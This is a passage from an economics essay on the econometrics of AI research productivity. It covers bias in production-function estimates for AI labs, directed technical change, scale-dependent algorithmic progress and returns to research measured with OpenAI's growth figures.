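With two inputs, the bias can also hide the contribution of staff. Suppose a lab sets its headcount without regard to ω and then buys compute according to k = l + ω + z, where l is the logarithm of research staff. If both true elasticities are 0.5, the regression gives 1 for compute and 0 for staff. Among labs with equal headcounts, those with more compute tend to have better ideas, so the regression attributes the effect of those ideas to compute. Among labs with equal compute, those with more staff tend to have worse ideas, which cancels out what the staff contribute. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers (2018), in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions*, found this pattern in data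 on Colombian and Chilean plants. Ordinary regressions overstated the elasticity of output to materials, which plants can adjust quickly, and understated the elasticities to capital and labour.

With one input, the bias equals the correlation between k and ω times the standard deviation of ω, divided by the standard deviation of k. The bias is limited in the computer-vision data because compute varies so widely there. Suppose the standard deviation is 2.3 (a factor of ten) for log compute (k) and 0.3 for idea quality (ω), and their correlation is 0.3. The regression then overstates compute's elasticity by about 0.04, or a quarter of the published 0.15 to 0.18. Compute varies much less among a few labs of similar size, so the bias there could be larger.

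Estimates of σ based on the mix of inputs are less vulnerable to this problem. An idea that makes all research more productive leads a lab to buy more compute and hire more people, but it doesn't change the best ratio between them. Inoue, Taniguchi and Yamada (2022), in *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*, point out that the equation linking input ratios to relative prices also holds whatever the markup or the returns to scale. Estimates of σ can still be biased if B_K/B_L changes together with w/p. Whitfill and Wu list simultaneity among the limitations of their estimates, and they use only firm effects to address it.

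### What firm effects remove

In the 1950s, economists began using firm effects to address simultaneity. These effects control for a lab's lasting advantages, such as better research managers, but not for an idea that the lab had in 2021 and acted on in 2022.

Firm effects can make the bias worse, because they also remove useful variation. In the one-input example, suppose that half the variance of ω is permanent and that 90% of the variance of z is permanent, the latter because some labs belong to cloud companies and always have easier access to chips. The firm effects leave a variance of 0.5 for ω and 0.1 for z, so the overstatement rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

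Ackerberg and colleagues report that, in practice, regressions with firm effects often have the opposite problem, giving implausibly low estimates of capital's contribution and of returns to scale. One possible reason is measurement error, which makes up a larger share of the remaining variation once firm effects remove the permanent differences between firms. An economist studying AI labs could face both problems, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

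### Inferring productivity from investment

Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, instead inferred ω from firms' investment decisions. They assumed that a firm's investment depends only on its existing capital and ω, and that investment always rises with ω. Two firms with the same capital and the same investment in a given year must then be equally productive.

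They also made assumptions about timing. A firm knows its current productivity but not its future productivity, which depends on the current level and on chance. It decides this year's capital stock a year ahead, because equipment takes time to order and install, and it chooses labour freely each year. The estimation then has two stages:

1. The economist regresses output on labour and a flexible function of capital and investment. The function accounts for ω and for capital's own contribution, which leaves an unbiased coefficient on labour.
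2. The economist tries a value for capital's coefficient, calculates each firm's implied ω and predicts it from the previous year's. The part that the prediction misses is the year's surprise. The firm chose its capital before the surprise, so the right coefficient is the one that makes the two uncorrelated.

Olley and Pakes also corrected for plant closures. A plant with a lot of capital can survive bad news that would close a smaller one, so unproductive plants tend to be more common among large survivors than small ones. Olley and Pakes got markedly different estimates from those of traditional methods. They found that productivity growth rose after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants. A panel of leading AI labs also has a selection problem, because it leaves out companies that bought compute and hired researchers but never reached the frontier.

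Many plants invest nothing in some years, and it is hard to infer their productivity from a zero. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) therefore replaced investment with intermediate inputs, such as materials, which plants buy all the time. The rest of the procedure is similar.

Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw, which they call functional dependence, in the first stage of both methods. If a firm chooses labour freely after learning ω, labour depends only on capital and ω, and the flexible function already accounts for both. Two firms with the same capital and investment then also have the same labour, so there are no differences in labour from which to estimate its coefficient.

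Their correction adds labour to the flexible function. The first stage then only separates ε from the rest of output, and the second stage estimates the labour and capital coefficients together. It also allows for hiring costs, lasting wage differences between firms, and firms that choose labour before materials. It still assumes that one unobserved variable explains why otherwise identical firms invest or buy materials differently.

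The corrected procedure can produce false estimates because the function it minimises has a spurious minimum, as Kim, Luo and Su (2019) confirmed in simulations in *A Robust Approach to Estimating Production Functions*. With many firms, this may not matter, because the false estimates lie at extreme coefficient values that an economist can rule out. With only four labs, an economist can't rely on being able to rule them out.

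### Using spending shares

Gandhi and colleagues showed that these methods fail when the production function directly includes materials or another flexible input, unless something besides productivity also changes how much of that input firms buy. Price changes over time could provide that variation, but in simulations they worked poorly even in fairly long panels. Estimates for AI labs that face a single compute price each year would have the same problem.

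Their solution uses the firm's budget. A competitive firm buys materials until another dollar's worth adds a dollar to expected revenue, so materials' share of expected revenue equals the elasticity of output to materials. For actual revenue, the relation is

ln(materials spending/revenue) = constant + ln(elasticity to materials) − ε

The economist regresses the left side on capital, labour and materials, which shows how the elasticity varies with the input mix. Integrating the elasticity gives the part of the production function that depends on materials, and past input choices identify the rest, much as in Olley and Pakes's second stage. The method doesn't require prices to differ between firms, but it assumes that firms take the prices of output and materials as given.

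### When technology is biased

The methods so far assume that ω raises the usefulness of every input by the same percentage. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018), in *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change*, allow for a second unobserved term that makes only labour more useful. They used a survey of 2,375 Spanish manufacturing firms in ten industries from 1990 to 2006, with separate price data for each firm. Their main equation is the input-ratio equation with materials (M) in place of compute:

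ln(M/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p_M) + (1−σ)·ln B_L

Here p_M is the price of materials. For a given σ, the equation gives B_L for every firm and year. Suppose materials per worker rise by 6% while wages rise by 2% relative to materials prices. If σ is 0.6, the price change explains 1.2 points of the increase, and B_L must have grown by 4.8/0.4, or 12%. If σ is 0.8, B_L must have grown by 22%.

To estimate σ, Doraszelski and Jaumandreu assumed that this year's B_L depends on last year's level, on research and development (R&D) spending, and on a surprise. They used the equation to write last year's B_L in terms of last year's inputs and prices, which left only the surprise in the error term. The firm made last year's decisions before the surprise, so they can be used to estimate σ even though this year's cannot.

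Ordinary regressions with a time trend gave elasticities of substitution from 0.79 to 1.85, above 1 in nine of the ten industries, while Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's method gave 0.44 to 0.80. They attribute the difference partly to wages being higher where labour is more productive. If B_L is typically c% higher when the relative wage is 1% higher, the ordinary regression gives σ + (1−σ)·c instead of σ. An estimate of 1.2 when the true σ is 0.6 implies c = 1.5, which could happen if wages reflect only part of the differences in workers' productivity.

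The new estimates passed most tests of their assumptions. The assumption that past wages were unrelated to the surprises failed its test in three industries. Removing wage differences due to workers' skills had no systematic effect on the results. A simpler version that ignored outsourcing and temporary workers failed its tests in five industries. AI labs also buy in work, such as data labelling, so part of their research labour may appear in their accounts as purchases from suppliers.

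Labour-augmenting technology raised output by about 1.5% a year, and neutral technology added about the same. Biased technology was also the main reason labour's share of variable costs fell. Ordinary regressions would instead have suggested that materials and labour were substitutes in most of Spanish manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 comes from an ordinary regression without even a time trend.

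*Production Function Estimation with Factor-Augmenting Technology* (Demirer, 2025) replaces the CES function with a much wider class of production functions. The method assumes that labour and materials are both flexible and that firms take input prices as given. Demirer compares firms that have the same capital and used the same inputs the year before. If one of them now has an unusual ratio of materials to labour, its labour-augmenting productivity must have changed unexpectedly. The firm's rank by this ratio within the group measures the unexpected change.

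Demirer applied the method to manufacturing in Chile, Colombia, India, Turkey and the United States. Compared with the method's estimates, a Cobb-Douglas function with only neutral technology understated the output elasticity of capital by 25.8% on average and overstated that of labour and materials combined by 11.1%. But Demirer proved that the method cannot identify σ unless input prices vary between firms for reasons unrelated to productivity. This result extends the 1978 non-identification theorem to data on many firms.

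*Identification of Gross Output Production Functions with Nonseparable Productivity* (Pan) allows one unobserved productivity term to affect inputs in different ways. The method requires a flexible intermediate input and many firms, but not input prices or flexible labour. In Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007, Pan found that technological change, with inputs held fixed, raised the marginal product of capital by 32%, of materials by 22% and of labour by 12%. Labour's actual marginal product nevertheless rose the most, because each worker had more capital and materials. Similarly, an AI researcher who gets ten times as many chips may become much more productive even if B_L hasn't changed.

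Without further restrictions, Pan's method recovers elasticities only at the input mixes that firms chose, so it can't by itself support a forecast of the effects of a hundredfold increase in AI labour.

Inferring several kinds of productivity from a firm's choices requires specific assumptions about how the firm maximises profit. *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation* (2025) avoids this inference and estimates the production function without modelling how productivity changes over time.

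### Where AI labs break the assumptions

The first obstacle is the small number of AI labs. The theory behind these estimators assumes that the number of firms grows without limit while the number of years stays fixed. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu had at least 146 firms in each industry for their main estimates. Olley and Pakes's method lets the link between investment and productivity differ from year to year, so an economist with four labs would have to fit a flexible function of capital and investment to four points each year. Using the same function for every year would provide more points, but would require assuming that a lab in 2016 was as productive as a lab in 2024 with the same chips and investment.

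Most of the methods also require a measure of each firm's output, which is missing for AI labs, and revenue is a poor substitute. Chow, Kasahara and Sugita (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function*, prove that revenue data can identify a production function without data on quantities when firms are monopolistic competitors. But an AI lab earns its revenue by serving models to customers. That revenue depends on past research, marketing and serving capacity, so it only weakly reflects how much the lab's algorithms improved that year.

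Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, argue that standard methods also struggle in academic science because output is hard to observe, many inputs have no price, and researchers face large adjustment costs. They instead asked professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work, and used the answers to infer how productive the professors believed themselves to be.

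Labs commit to much of their compute years ahead. This fits Olley and Pakes's assumption about capital well, since a lab that signed a contract in 2024 could not have been responding to an idea it had in 2026. But the assumption applies only to the lab's total compute. A lab can increase its research compute within days by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments, so it can still respond to a promising idea even if it can't buy more chips.

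Moving chips between uses also affects their effective price. If a lab can't quickly get more chips, the cost of an experiment is the revenue the lab loses by serving fewer customers, which may be far above the rental rate. Using the rental rate in the equations then misrepresents the lab's incentives. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu handled a similar problem with permanent employees, who are costly to hire and fire, by using information on temporary workers, whose numbers firms can adjust quickly. Compute on short-term contracts could serve the same purpose if AI labs reported it separately from long-term commitments.

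Hiring is slow too. If a lab makes only half of its desired change in K/L in the first year after a price change, and the true long-run σ is 1.2, the estimate from that year's data will be 0.6. The correction by Ackerberg and colleagues allows for slow hiring, but it requires data on output. Demirer's method and the cost-share rule assume that labs can adjust their inputs freely.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the market for AI chips isn't competitive, though they cite evidence that owning and renting chips cost about the same. Nvidia's market power is less of a problem than it seems, because a lab that can buy as many chips as it wants at a high price still balances that price against wages. Problems arise when chips are rationed or when the lab's own orders raise the price. If ordering 4% more chips raises the price by 1%, an extra chip costs the lab 25% more than its listed price, because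 the lab also pays more for all the others. Like the hidden cost of hiring, this gap would bias σ if it widened as the lab grew.

Investment also reflects factors other than productivity. Investors may put more money into a lab after one of its products becomes popular, and the lab may order chips because it expects more customers. An economist using Olley and Pakes's method would interpret both as signs of better research. In a narrow manufacturing industry, an economist can hope that firms differ little in their funding and expected demand, but a lab owned by Google and a start-up that depends on its next funding round clearly face different constraints.

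Finally, ideas spread between labs, which can violate Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's assumption that surprises in a firm's productivity are unrelated to its earlier decisions. Suppose a lab hears in December about a rival's discovery and orders more chips, but benefits from the discovery only the following year. The resulting rise in productivity looks like a surprise to the economist, although the lab had already acted on it. Year effects remove the part of the discovery's effect that is the same for every lab, but not the advantage of the labs that heard about it first.

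### What labs could publish

Better disclosure would remove some of these obstacles:

| Method | Data that labs would have to publish | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Olley and Pakes, corrected by Ackerberg and colleagues | Yearly A, research compute, staff and chip orders | Too few labs, and funding also drives orders |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Spending on research compute and the value of research output | Research output has no market price |
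| Doraszelski and Jaumandreu, input-ratio equation | Research compute, staff, pay and each lab's compute prices by contract length | Few labs, slow hiring and leaked ideas |
| Demirer | Yearly A, inputs and spending on each | Too few labs, and no estimate of σ without independent price differences |
| Pan | Yearly A, inputs and the value of research output | Too few labs, and research output has no market price |

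Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's input-ratio equation is the most promising, because it doesn't require any measure of research output. Write x for ln(K/L) and r for ln(w/p), and suppose that a fraction ρ of any bias in technology carries over to the next year. The equation becomes

x_t − ρ·x_(t−1) = constant + σ·(r_t − ρ·r_(t−1)) + surprise

If ρ is 1, this is a regression of yearly changes in the input mix on yearly changes in relative prices. Four labs observed for seven years provide 24 pairs of consecutive years, which is enough to estimate σ and ρ, though not precisely. The estimates would rely on the assumptions that all the labs have the same ρ and that last year's wages and inputs are unrelated to this year's surprise.

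Errors in measuring compute would remain even with better disclosure. *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2016) uses past investment to predict badly measured capital, while controlling for persistent productivity. Past chip orders could similarly help predict research compute, but this method also needs a measure of output.

Records from a single large lab could solve the shortage of observations, because they could show the staff, compute and efficiency gains of each of its many research teams. Teams with promising ideas would still get more compute, but an economist could use the size of a team's compute request as a sign of how promising the team thought its idea was, much as Olley and Pakes used investment to infer productivity. This would work only if better ideas always led to larger requests and nothing else affected the size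 of a request. If a team leader always asked for twice as much compute as the team needed, for example, the economist would overestimate how promising the team thought its idea was.

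## When technology itself responds to inputs and prices

Methods that correct for unobserved productivity allow a lab's inputs to respond to its technology, but technology can also respond to inputs. A lab with many chips and few researchers has good reason to build tools that save researchers' time. The bias in its technology, B_K/B_L, then depends on its compute per researcher, K/L, and therefore on prices. This effect, which economists call directed technical change, changes what a regression of K/L on the relative price w/p measures, even with perfect data.

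### Acemoglu's theory

Daron Acemoglu's 2002 paper *Directed Technical Change* presents the standard version of the theory. In its model, firms choose which of two inputs to develop technology for, based on profit. The price effect favours the scarce input, because the goods it produces sell for more. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because more units of it can use the new technology. For an AI lab with many chips relative to researchers, the price effect encourages tools that help researchers, and the market-size effect encourages methods that get more out of each chip.

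The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides which effect is stronger. In the CES function for research effort, a small increase in B_K makes each of the K units of compute more useful, and an equal increase in B_L does the same for each of the L researchers. The value of the first improvement relative to the second is

(price of useful compute ÷ price of useful labour) × (K/L)

The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Under a CES function, the relative price of useful compute varies with its relative quantity to the power −1/σ, so the relative value is proportional to

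(B_K·K / B_L·L)^(−1/σ) · (K/L)

In Acemoglu's basic model, a dollar of innovation buys a fixed increase in either technology. Innovators work on the more valuable one until the relative value reaches a constant, which happens when

B_K/B_L = constant · (K/L)^(σ−1)

Suppose compute per researcher rises tenfold. With σ = 0.5, the price effect is larger than the market-size effect, and researchers become 3.2 times as useful relative to compute. With σ = 1.5, the market-size effect is larger, and compute becomes 3.2 times as useful relative to researchers. Both changes increase demand for compute relative to staff, because more useful researchers need more experiments when the two inputs are complements, and more useful compute replaces researchers when the two inputs are substitutes.

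Combining this result with the cost-minimisation condition gives

p/w = constant · (K/L)^(σ−2)

In Acemoglu's long-run result, an input's relative reward is proportional to its relative supply raised to the power σ−2. With fixed technology the power is −1/σ, so an input that becomes more abundant always becomes relatively cheaper. Once technology has adjusted, it can become relatively more expensive if σ is above 2. Acemoglu used this to explain how American graduates' pay could rise relative to other workers' while their relative numbers were also rising.

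### What a long-run regression measures

Solving for the input mix gives K/L = constant · (w/p)^(1/(2−σ)). If technology has had time to adjust, a regression of ln(K/L) on ln(w/p) therefore estimates 1/(2−σ) instead of σ. The coefficient is 0.67 when σ is 0.5, and 2 when σ is 1.5.

The difference builds up in rounds. If σ is 0.5 and w/p rises by 1%, the lab first raises its compute per researcher by 0.5%. Innovation then makes researchers relatively more useful, which raises the ratio by another 0.125%, and later rounds bring the total to 0.67%. Each round is (σ−1)² times the previous one, so the rounds shrink only if σ is below 2. If σ is above 2, the lab would keep moving towards one input even at constant prices.

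The long-run coefficient is always at least as large as σ and lies on the same side of 1, so it correctly shows whether the inputs are complements or substitutes, even though it gives the wrong value of σ. It cannot fall below 0.5, its value when σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu's compute specification gave 2.58, which would imply a σ of 1.61 if technology had fully adjusted. Their frontier-experiments estimate of −0.10 is too low to be a long-run coefficient in this model.

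The imaginary lab's steady trends fitted every σ except 1, but the theory narrows these to a single value. In the long run of the basic model, B_K/B_L grows as fast as the ratio of compute spending to staff spending. The logarithm of the lab's spending ratio rose by 0.175 a year, so b is 0.175 and σ is 1.33. This result relies entirely on an assumption about how innovation works.

Acemoglu also considers state dependence, where past improvements to one kind of technology make further improvements of the same kind easier. The long-run coefficient is then (1−δσ)/(2−σ−δ), where δ is the strength of state dependence, from 0 (the basic model) to 1 (full state dependence). With a true σ of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.67 at δ = 0, 0.75 at δ = 0.5 and 1 at δ = 1. Under full state dependence, the coefficient is 1 for every σ below 1, so the long-run response can't be used to estimate how strongly the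 inputs complement each other.

### Which elasticity a forecast needs

If AI systems suddenly multiply a lab's research labour, the lab will still have methods and tools developed for a different mix of labour and compute. Forecasting the first months therefore requires σ, while forecasting a decade of adjustment requires the long-run elasticity, because by then innovation will have shifted towards the input that has become scarce or abundant.

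The table below repeats the earlier calculation, with compute fixed and equal weights on the inputs. In the "adjusted" columns, the lab can shift its technology between B_K and B_L but keeps their sum constant, so these columns leave out overall progress.

| Staff multiplied by | σ = 0.5, fixed technology | σ = 0.5, adjusted | σ = 1.5, fixed technology | σ = 1.5, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
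| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.92 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 22.44 | 30.25 |
| any number | below 2 | below 4 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With σ = 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in staff, compute becomes ten times as useful relative to researchers, and the ceiling doubles but doesn't disappear. The lab would make compute more useful by, for example, learning more from each small experiment, as in Davidson's argument that researchers could extrapolate from ever smaller runs.

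Using the long-run coefficient of 0.67 to predict the immediate effect of a hundredfold increase would give 3.31 instead of 1.98. Using the short-run σ for the distant future would underestimate the effect. The length of the short run is also uncertain, since automated researchers might redevelop a lab's methods much faster than human teams have.

### Why a time trend does not solve the problem

A straight-line trend cannot fully capture a bias that responds to prices, because the bias shifts when prices do. Suppose compute gets steadily cheaper relative to wages for five years and then its relative price levels off. If σ is 0.5, researchers become steadily more useful relative to compute for five years, and then their relative usefulness levels off too. A straight line misses the bend in both series, so the part of the bias it leaves out is correlated with the part of w/p it leaves out.

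If technology adjusts immediately, the regression with a trend still gives 1/(2−σ). In the omitted-trend formula, σ + (σ−1)·c, the value of c is (σ−1)/(2−σ), so a true σ of 0.5 again gives an estimate of 0.67. If technology takes years to adjust, brief price movements hardly affect it, and an estimate based on those movements is closer to σ. Data from the same lab could then give an elasticity of 0.52 for yearly changes and 0.65 for changes over a decade, and both could be correct for their time horizons.

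Year effects work better if innovations spread quickly between labs, because the bias in technology then depends on the whole industry's input mix, and wage differences between labs can identify the short-run σ. They fail if each lab develops tools for its own mix and keeps them secret. Adding last year's K/L to the equation based on Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's method could capture how a lab's technology responds to its own mix, but would require estimating another coefficient from the same 24 observations.

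Estimates that allow for biased technology can also show bias where none exists. In *The identification of directed technical change revisited*, Saam (2014) simulated economies and estimated production functions that did not always have the true mathematical form. In some simulations technological change was neutral, but the estimates showed it strongly directed towards one input. This happened with both the CES function and the translog, a more flexible function in which the elasticity of substitution can vary with the input mix.

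Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI labs, whose compute per researcher may have risen 10,000-fold since 2012. If σ changed over that range, a regression that assumes a constant σ could attribute the effect to technology. Analysts might then conclude that labs had directed their innovation towards compute, when the labs had only moved along a production function in which σ varies.

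### Algorithms that work better at scale

The clearest evidence on the direction of AI progress concerns the size of training runs. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implied that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by testing the inventions behind it.

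They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM network, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

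Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the relationship

prediction error − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so most improvements since 2017 help about equally at small and large scales.

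Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data (Chinchilla scaling) contributes 3.7, and innovations that work equally well at every scale contribute 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold.

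The total is much less certain than the difference between the two curves. The 2023 budget is over a million times the smallest budget in the fits. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the result measured at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. But Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tuned large LSTMs much less thoroughly than Transformers, and better tuning could reduce the difference. The Chinchilla contribution comes from a formula and assumes that developers followed the older rule before switching. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning.

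Algorithmic efficiency, A, is harder to use as a measure of a lab's research output because it depends on scale. According to the fitted exponents, doubling a Transformer's training compute increases its advantage over an LSTM by about 31%. If a lab doubled its compute and discovered nothing, its algorithms would therefore seem to have improved by about 31% when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement against another Transformer of the same type. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Panel data on labs need the same reference algorithm and level of compute for every measurement, or growth in the size of training runs will be counted as research output.

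### Finding an algorithm and using it

An algorithm that works best in large training runs may still take little compute to discover. Forecasts of progress with fixed compute should therefore consider both the compute needed to discover an algorithm and the scale at which it becomes useful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable algorithms require a lot of compute both to discover and to be useful.

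Josephson and colleagues reviewed the development of several model families and tested some innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They called an innovation compute-dependent if it worked well in large models but helped little or did harm in small ones. Three innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. They compared this with the Transformer's gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and estimated that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of historical gains.

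That percentage is weak evidence. The experiments used only one size of model, so the division into two groups depends partly on which published models adopted each method. Nearly all the innovations classed as compute-dependent were the Transformer or its derivatives, so the result largely describes one invention. Large models may also use a method mainly because it saves memory, which is little evidence of how much compute it took to discover.

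*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total operations needed to develop an innovation from the number of chips needed at once. Some innovations take many operations to develop because researchers have to train large models. Others, such as better ways of dividing work between chips, need many chips at once but few operations in total. A lab with a large cluster could test the second kind even if it could not carry out many full training runs.

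Josephson also discusses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used more powerful chips. DeepSeek's search for savings fits the price effect, since compute was its scarce input. But according to Josephson, the model's most important innovations worked best at large scale. DeepSeek shows that a lab with less compute can find efficient algorithms, but not how much progress would be possible with only small training runs.

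### Does progress need scale, or did labs look for it there?

Cunningham and colleagues describe two explanations for scale-dependent progress. The first is that better algorithms inherently need more compute. The usual model makes capability C equal to A·T, where T is training compute, so a doubling of A always doubles capability. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

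If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms. Automated researchers working with fixed compute would eventually stop making models more capable, however many algorithms they discovered.

The second explanation is directed technical change. Labs expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in larger runs. They had little reason to develop, and no way to test, algorithms that needed far more compute than they could obtain. If compute stopped growing, they might focus on getting more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute, but only if the direction of research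 changed.

Gundlach and colleagues have been said to "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. The different slopes for LSTMs and Transformers do contradict a model in which every algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. The experiments give less support to the opposite extreme, because most of the other innovations helped about as much in small runs as in larger ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future, and as compatible with arguments both for and against a software-only intelligence explosion.

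Measuring progress at several fixed compute budgets would show how strong the scale dependence is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and assumes that better algorithms shift the whole line upwards. If they make the line steeper instead, gains are larger at larger budgets. The paper proposes checking this by comparing gains across fixed budgets, but leaves that for future work. However, larger gains at larger budgets could arise either because better algorithms inherently help large runs more or because labs have mostly tried to improve large runs.

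To tell the explanations apart, an economist would need to observe sustained research aimed at small training runs. Two groups of similar ability could spend several years improving algorithms, one for a small, fixed training budget and the other for a growing one. If progress inherently needs scale, the small-budget group should run out of useful improvements much sooner. If the direction of past research explains the pattern, the small-budget group should make rapid progress at its own budget, although its algorithms might work less well in large runs.

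In NanoGPT, a project in which contributors compete to train a small language model faster, each 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500 of human labour, according to Cunningham and colleagues' interviews with contributors. At that price, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000. Comparing small and much larger runs would also require the cost of a 1% improvement in the larger runs, and evidence of how both costs rise as the easy improvements run out. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 suggests that progress towards a modest target can be fast, but it doesn't measure how much research went into reaching that target.

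Labs' records of rejected ideas could provide another test. If labs deliberately chose algorithms that work at scale, their records should contain many methods that gave large gains in small runs but were abandoned because the gains shrank in larger ones. Retesting those methods at a fixed small budget would show how much small-scale progress the labs passed up. If few of them gave substantial gains, it would seem much less plausible that labs could keep progressing on fixed compute by changing the direction of their research.

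## Estimating the return to research when progress feeds on itself

Redirecting research towards small training runs would help a lab with fixed compute only if the research still produced enough progress. The return to research, λ/(1−φ), measures how much progress research produces. The usual estimate is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (F). This estimate is reliable only if progress has been steady and the measured inputs are the ones that caused it.

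### What steady growth can identify

Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of A, written g_A:

g_A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln(g_A)/dt = λ·g_F − (1−φ)·g_A

Here g_F is the growth rate of research effort, and the left side is the rate at which the pace of progress itself changes. Growing effort pushes the pace up, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas drags it down. The drag is stronger when A grows faster, so the two eventually balance. The pace is then steady, and

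g_A/g_F = λ/(1−φ)

Because steady growth identifies only this ratio, economists can separate λ from φ only when the pace of growth changes. Suppose A and F have both tripled every year and the lab then freezes its research effort. Over the next year, A would rise 2.1-fold if λ = 1 and φ = 0, and 2.4-fold if both are 0.5. Existing estimates of annual progress differ by far more than the gap between these two figures. A sudden doubling of effort would be more informative, because its immediate effect on the pace of progress depends only on λ, but labs have mostly expanded smoothly.

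When ln A and ln F both follow straight lines, every year gives the same ratio of their growth rates, so the whole series amounts to one data point. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a rule of thumb for trends that are nearly straight. The number of observations that help to separate the exponents is the actual number multiplied by 1−ρ², where ρ is the correlation between ln A and ln F. In American data for 1948 to 2014, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so the 67 years of data provide about three useful observations.

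If the pace isn't steady, the growth ratio misses the true return by a predictable amount:

λ/(1−φ) = g_A/g_F + [d ln(g_A)/dt] / [(1−φ)·g_F]

The ratio is too low when progress is accelerating and too high when it is slowing down. After a change in g_F, the gap between the current pace and the new steady pace halves roughly every 0.69/(λ·g_F) years. For a lab that triples its effort every year, the gap halves in about 8 months if λ is 1 and 15 months if λ is 0.5. For the American economy, where research effort grew by about 5% a year, halving takes more than 13 years even if λ is 1. The fast growth of AI research effort is therefore an advantage for estimation, because the pace may settle within a few years.

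### Weighting the inputs by cost

Research effort has no direct measure, so its growth has to come from the growth of compute and staff:

g_F = ε_K·g_K + ε_L·g_L

The weights ε_K and ε_L are the elasticities of research effort with respect to each input. Cunningham and colleagues set each weight to the input's share of research spending, which equals its elasticity if the lab minimises its costs and F has constant returns to scale.

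Assuming constant returns does not make the model less general here, because F is an index without a natural unit, and λ absorbs any gains or losses from operating at a larger scale.

Equating the shares with the elasticities assumes that a lab minimises its costs. If cheap chips from investors or limits on hiring distort the lab's choices, the two are no longer equal. How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for, as OpenAI's figures show.

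### The figures for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill estimated the return for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic rates per year, compute spending grew by 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold) and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1 (threefold). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, the midpoint between 0.59 and 0.75. The lower figure is compute's share of OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on salaries and research compute. The higher one counts only research staff, but includes their shares and a wider range of R&D costs. The calculation is

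g_F = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

λ/(1−φ) = 1.1/1.15 = 0.96

If compute is fixed and the function is Cobb-Douglas, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by only 0.33%. The return to labour alone is then about 0.32, and a software-only explosion requires it to exceed 1.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gave compute a weight of only 0.20, because American research and development organisations spend about 80% of their value added on payroll. Value added excludes services bought from other firms, such as rented cloud compute, so 0.20 is probably too low for an AI lab. The table applies a range of weights to OpenAI's growth rates.

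| Weight on compute | Return to all research effort | Return to labour alone, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

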